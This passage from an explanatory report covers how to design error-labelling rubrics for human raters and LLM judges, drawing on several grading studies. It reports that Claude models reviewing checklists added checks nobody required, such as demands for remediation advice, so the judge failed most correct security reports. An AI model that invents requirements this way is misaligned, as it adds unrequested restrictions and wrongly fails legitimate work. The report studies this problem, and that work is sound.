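0.143 = 0.90u + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.08 × (0.90 − u)

This gives u = 0.05, or 5%. The simpler formula, which ignores the wrong attributions, would have given 7.7%. In larger tables, each answer can depend on all the true categories, so a computer inverts the matrix to solve the equations together.

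Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with six categories, using 200 items to estimate the matrix. The correction lowered the count for one category from 312 to 265, close to the true count of 250. For another category, it lowered the count from 322 to 280, when the true count was 300.

The method needs many more reference labels as the number of categories grows. With 14 error labels and "no error", there are 210 separate rates to estimate, and there may be only a few cases of each rare error. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories. If a summary can have several labels, every combination is a separate category, so even the editor's three labels produce eight categories. Correcting each label separately may be more practical, but the false-positive rate for "unsupported claim" will then depend on how common wrong attributions are.

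## Which changes to a rubric reduce the distortions?

If the bridge example distorts the grades, an editor could delete it, but graders would then lose whatever it clarified. In Popov and colleagues' translation study, short examples raised both the judge's precision and its recall. Most remedies therefore keep the example and change the text around it. The evidence for these remedies is indirect, because none of the studies in this section varied only the example failures, and most measured scores or pass-or-fail verdicts rather than error labels.

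### Helping graders generalise from an example

A grader who sees only the bridge summary can't tell whether it fails because of the date, the size of the discrepancy, or the contradiction with the article. A second failure with an invented cause would show that a failure doesn't have to involve a date. A passing example, such as the accurate bridge summary that says "in May", would show that a difference in wording isn't enough to fail a summary. The rubric can also state that the label applies when the summary contradicts the article or adds a claim the article doesn't make.

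The *JuICE* results suggest that varied examples may prevent narrowing but not over-detection. Finkelstein and colleagues' study comes closest to testing passing examples. Its judge repeated fewer of the example errors when it also saw more correct text, though all the translations were of the same sentence. Passing examples also carry a risk, since a prompt with mostly acceptable answers made Ahmad and colleagues' judge far too lenient.

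Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, found a similar problem when the example was a good answer instead of a failure. Their software uses a language model to write rubrics. In one version, a model compared a response with a human expert's answer, listed the response's flaws, and turned them into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, so they risked penalising other valid answers. The researchers give no figures for this, but the cause is probably the same as with the bridge example, since a single case doesn't show which of its features matter.

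Their software tests each criterion on several responses from a stronger and a weaker model. It drops a criterion if the weaker model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher, or if an evasive answer could satisfy it. In the first round, this pruning shortened the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7, and the rank correlation between its scores and those from expert rubrics rose slightly, from 0.395 to 0.408.

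A stated rule should describe the error instead of listing known cases. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Claude models graded reports on the security of 12 invented cloud-computing systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. One checklist included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. With it, the judge caught all 12 reports that left out a weakness the checklist's author had not anticipated.

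The researchers then asked several models to review the checklist for ambiguity and gaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote the open question as a list of expected items, and with that list the judge caught only 25% of those omissions. If the editor's definition lists cases, such as "wrong dates, numbers and places", a grader may similarly let an invented cause pass.

### Reducing false flags

Asking graders to quote the faulty words should discourage over-detection, because they can't quote an error that isn't there. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* uses this idea in its grading method, RULERS. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which the software locks so that the judge uses the same criteria every time. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the response. The software verifies this evidence where it can. A statistical model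 fitted to 200 human-scored responses then converts the marks into scores on the human scale.

RULERS agreed with human scores more closely than four other methods did in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows weighted kappa and its standard error.

| Test | Full method | Without locked criteria | Without quoted evidence |
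|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 0.683 ± 0.041 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.506 ± 0.023 | 0.509 ± 0.022 |
| Summaries | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.341 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 |
| Text generated from data | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.548 ± 0.041 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |

Both parts helped on every test, but the gains are small relative to the standard errors, so chance could explain any one of them. A judge can also agree more closely with human scores without making fewer false flags.

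Quotation won't stop every false flag. A grader who thinks imprecise dates are errors can quote "March" accurately, and software will find the word in the summary. Asking for a second quotation, from the passage in the article that the claim supposedly contradicts, might help, though none of these studies tests this. The grader would then have to put "March" next to "12 March" and might notice that they are compatible.

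A "no error" option lets graders say that nothing is wrong, whereas an instruction to find the error implies that there is one. The option may not be enough, since Pitre and colleagues' judge had it and still found errors in most successful debates. They didn't run the same prompt without the option, so its effect is unknown. It has almost no downside with an LLM judge, but a hurried human rater could use it to avoid a difficult case.

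A severity threshold defines which faults graders should ignore. MagicSchool used one when it required a failure to dominate the response, but it made other changes at the same time. Asgari and colleagues have clearer evidence from RAGTruth, a set of summaries and answers that annotators had checked for claims the source didn't support. Using a checklist of ten requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, the judge passed only 42.9% of the faithful responses. Claude then saw 48 responses with the annotators' verdicts and rewrote the checklist to target serious errors and exempt minor imprecision, paraphrase and light inference.

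On 112 other responses, the judge now passed 71.4% of the faithful ones. It caught 89.3% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 91.1% before, a loss of one response. When the model later reviewed the checklist without labels, it removed the exemption for minor errors, among other changes, and the pass rate for faithful responses fell to 46.4%. The exemptions were all added at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. They also reflect what these annotators were willing to accept. An editor who wants every wrong date corrected would need a lower threshold for failing a response.

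### Using labels to find unnecessary checks

Labels can also show that a whole check is unnecessary. For the security reports, Claude Opus 5.5 had written 4 to 10 yes-or-no checks per system, and a report had to pass all of them. Only 5.6% of the correct reports did. The researchers then showed the model 36 reports from four of the systems, each with a pass-or-fail label and the judge's answer to every check. One correct report had failed because it did not:

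- discuss logging on a second account
- discuss resource locks, which protect against accidental deletion
- recommend turning off anonymous access

The task required none of these. The model learned from such disagreements to treat advice on fixing the weaknesses as optional. With the new checklist, the judge passed 80.6–83.3% of the correct reports and still caught every flawed report it had caught before. The pass rate was 75% on the eight systems whose reports the model had not seen.

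The planted weaknesses, not human judgements, determined these labels, although the researchers told the model that security analysts had provided them. The labels for RAGTruth and for SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, came from people. On SummEdits, the revision raised the pass rate for consistent summaries from 72.5% to 78.4%, or three more of the 51 summaries.

To find out which checks cause false failures, Asgari and colleagues divide the blame equally among the checks that a sound response fails, so each of n failed checks receives 1/n. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it.

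The editor could apply this method to error labels. Suppose one sound summary receives both "unsupported claim" and "omission", and another receives only "unsupported claim". Each summary adds one point of blame, split equally among its labels, so "unsupported claim" gets 1.5 points and "omission" gets 0.5. Labels get credit for correctly flagged summaries in the same way. A label or check with much blame and little credit is a candidate for revision, unless it alone caught some of the faulty responses. One with no credit may still be necessary, because the labelled responses may not include the error it is meant to catch.

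A model's review of a rubric is no substitute for labels. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 spent four rounds reviewing a hand-written checklist that initially passed 97.2% of the correct security reports. The final checklists from two runs passed 5.6% and 11.1%, mainly because the model had added checks requiring advice on how to fix the weaknesses. Allowing it only to delete or merge checks prevented this, although the same restriction did some harm on SummEdits. All the judges and reviewers were Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

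### Keeping one fault to one label

The Reyes summary fits two labels, and an exclusion rule can settle which one to use. If the article contains the statement but credits it to someone else, only "wrong attribution" applies. A decision order extends this to the whole rubric. Graders could look for wrong attributions first, then unsupported claims, then omissions, and skip any words they have already labelled. They need to apply the order to each fault separately, or they will stop at the first error and miss the rest.

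The evidence for such rules is indirect, because He and colleagues tested their rules for difficult cases only together with worked examples. Merging overlapping criteria automatically is difficult. When Tkachenko and colleagues had language models search generated rubrics for duplicates, a broad filter removed distinct criteria, a cautious one left duplicates, and neither filter consistently improved the rubrics. The editor can write the exclusion rules by hand, since there are only three labels.

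An LLM judge can also consider each label in a separate call, so that its answer on one label can't influence the next. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports a similar test. LLM judges graded 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. The table shows how far the judges' scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a percentage of the scale.

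| Judge | All items in one call | One call per item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

Separate calls seemed to help the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though most of these differences could be due to chance. All five models are old, and current judges may have less trouble grading several items at once.

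Separate calls don't prevent double labels either. A judge that sees only the definition of "unsupported claim" will still flag the Reyes summary, because its prompt doesn't include the label that fits better. The editor would have to include the exclusion rule in each prompt or have software apply it afterwards. The editor would also pay for three calls per summary.

A more radical approach is to describe the fault before choosing a label. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) give a model the task, the response and a correct answer, but no list of error types, and ask it for the "one, most important, specific, clearly visible issue" in the response. The model then goes through the descriptions one at a time, adding each to an existing group or starting a new one. Since each response has one description, a single fault can't receive two labels, but any second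 fault isn't recorded.

The researchers tested this on about 300 faulty responses from 12 datasets. The strongest models' descriptions matched a human annotator's about two-thirds of the time, as judged by another language model. The method can also reveal problems that no one would have put in a rubric. On a set of questions about dates, the most common problem was that the scoring software had rejected correct answers because they gave the date as well as the letter of the right option.

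Free description doesn't guarantee accurate counts, though. In one task, a model had to rewrite toxic sentences politely. GPT-4o classified 12 failures as still toxic and 2 as refusals, while the human annotator counted 7 and 6. This may be because the judge sees the existing groups when it sorts each new description, so it could put doubtful cases in a broad early group, much as it might put them under a label that comes with an example. The method also examines only responses that already scored badly, so these results don't show whether it would invent faults in good summaries.

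### How detailed should a rubric be?

Most of these remedies make the rubric longer or divide it into more parts, and some researchers have found little benefit in either. Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default. They compared it with a decomposed version, in which a language model split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria and software fitted the weights to 85 artificial responses.

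The decomposed version was less accurate for every judge. GPT-4.1's average error rose from 13.4% to 13.6% of the scale on school essays, and from 9.8% to 23.5% on HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. HarmBench may be a poor fit for decomposition because the human graders had judged a single question, whether the chatbot complied. Splitting that question into nine subcriteria probably gave partial credit where the human graders would have given none.

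The report's headline result, that a single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the judges with weaker models that also used a single rubric, so it does not measure the effect of decomposition.

Dev and colleagues also had a model rewrite the rubrics with more explicit rules and examples of difficult cases. The error on essays stayed about the same for most judges. On HarmBench, it jumped to 43.6–43.7% for four of the five judges. Such similar results from different models suggest that the new prompt made them give almost every response the same score. If so, the prompt was broken, and the result is weak evidence against examples.

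*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, AAAI 2025) compared three levels of instruction for LLM judges. The judges scored responses from eight datasets on 34 qualities, such as fluency and logical correctness. The paper reports the average correlations between their scores and human scores.

| Judge | General request to rate quality | Name of the criterion | Definition and description of each score |
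|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion accounted for nearly all the improvement. Adding a full description helped more when the criterion was unusual. With descriptions added to the names, the average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340 on a set of creative stories and from 0.369 to 0.376 on news summaries. None of the prompts contained examples.

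*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* reports that scoring each trait separately and combining the scores helped on one set of essays but hurt on summaries. With GPT-4o mini, this method gave a weighted kappa of 0.557 on the essays, compared with 0.458 for a single overall score, and 0.089 on the summaries, compared with 0.328. RULERS did better than both methods, but it was also calibrated on the 200 human-scored responses. When the researchers calibrated the single overall score in the same way, it reached 0.541 on the essays, well below RULERS' 0.708, and 0.366 on the summaries, close to RULERS' 0.398.

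Asgari and colleagues gave their judge checklists of different lengths for the RAGTruth responses:

| Instructions | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, no checks | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

One of the ten checks prohibited conclusions that went beyond the source, and more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it. Answering from several passages usually requires some inference, which the annotators had accepted. When the judge instead read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses. The rule that any failed check fails the whole response was therefore a bigger problem than the length of the instructions.

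These studies also measure different things:

| Study | Task | Measure | Does it separate false flags from missed errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues | Scoring essays, biology work and chatbot safety | Average distance from expert scores | No |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | Scoring 34 qualities | Correlation | No |
| *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* | Scoring essays, summaries and other text | Weighted kappa | No |
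| Asgari and colleagues | Passing or failing reports, summaries and answers | Pass rate for correct responses and catch rate for flawed ones | Yes |

Correlation is the least useful measure for the editor's problem, because it wouldn't change at all if the bridge example lowered every score equally.

The results conflict partly because the researchers added different things. Extra criteria did harm when a language model invented requirements that people didn't care about, or when missing any one criterion could fail a response. Extra description made little difference when the judge already understood the criterion. A short rubric is probably enough for an editor who needs only one score per summary, but an editor who wants to know what went wrong needs separate labels, and should add detail mainly where human labels show that graders are misjudging what counts as a failure.

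### Training human raters

Human raters can study examples before they start and then grade from a form that contains only the definitions. They would discuss the bridge summary alongside other cases and learn why it fails, but they wouldn't see it each time they checked the form. This should weaken anchoring, although raters may also forget the distinctions they learned. An LLM judge has no memory between calls, so removing an example from its prompt removes the example's influence entirely.

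No study described here compares examples on the form with examples used only in training. The teaching assistants in Marshman and colleagues' study lost their extra strictness once they graded without the rubric, which is a reason to keep at least the definitions on the form. The undergraduates in Beckman and colleagues' study maintained their agreement after training, but they had a detailed rubric in front of them.

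Training often takes several rounds. In each round, raters independently label the same new set of summaries, compare their labels with the reference labels, and discuss the differences. The MAST annotators worked in rounds, but they were also revising the definitions, so practice alone can't explain their high agreement. Raters can also persuade each other to make the same mistake, so the last round should use summaries the group hasn't discussed, with reference labels from people outside the group.

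The RAND report contains no evidence on whether training works. Three administrative assistants completed a training module before grading essays, and three research assistants graded biology answers without one. Both the people and the tasks differed, so comparing the two groups' accuracy wouldn't isolate the effect of training.

### A new entry for "unsupported claim"

A revised version of the editor's entry could read:

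> Use the label "unsupported claim" if the summary contradicts the article or adds a claim that the article does not support, even if the rest of the summary is accurate. For example, use it if the article says that a bridge opened on 4 May and the summary says 14 May, or if the article says that a factory will close and the summary adds that its sales had fallen. Do not use it if the summary is merely less precise than the article, such as saying only that the bridge opened in May. If the article contains the statement but credits it to someone else, use only "wrong attribution". Quote the unsupported words, then the passage they contradict, or write "not in the article" if the article does not mention the subject. If there are no unsupported words, answer "no unsupported claim".

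Under this entry, Summary A of the library article gets no label, because "March" doesn't contradict "12 March". Summary B gets one label, for "after a fall in visitor numbers", and the Reyes summary gets only "wrong attribution". For human raters, the editor could move the three examples to the training material.

| Change | Purpose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting less precise wording | Fewer false flags | Tested by Asgari and colleagues as part of a larger revision |
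| Two different kinds of failure | Less narrowing | Partly tested in *JuICE*, where varied examples also brought more false flags |
| Quoting the summary | Fewer invented faults | Tested on scores in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, with small and uncertain gains |
| Quoting the article | Fewer flags for harmless differences | Only reasoned |
| A passing example | Less anchoring | Only reasoned |
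| Counting a single claim | Fewer missed errors | Only reasoned |
| An exclusion rule | One label per fault | Only reasoned |
| A "no unsupported claim" answer | Fewer forced labels | Only reasoned |

Of the untested changes, the passing example is the easiest to check, because the four-version experiment already includes it.
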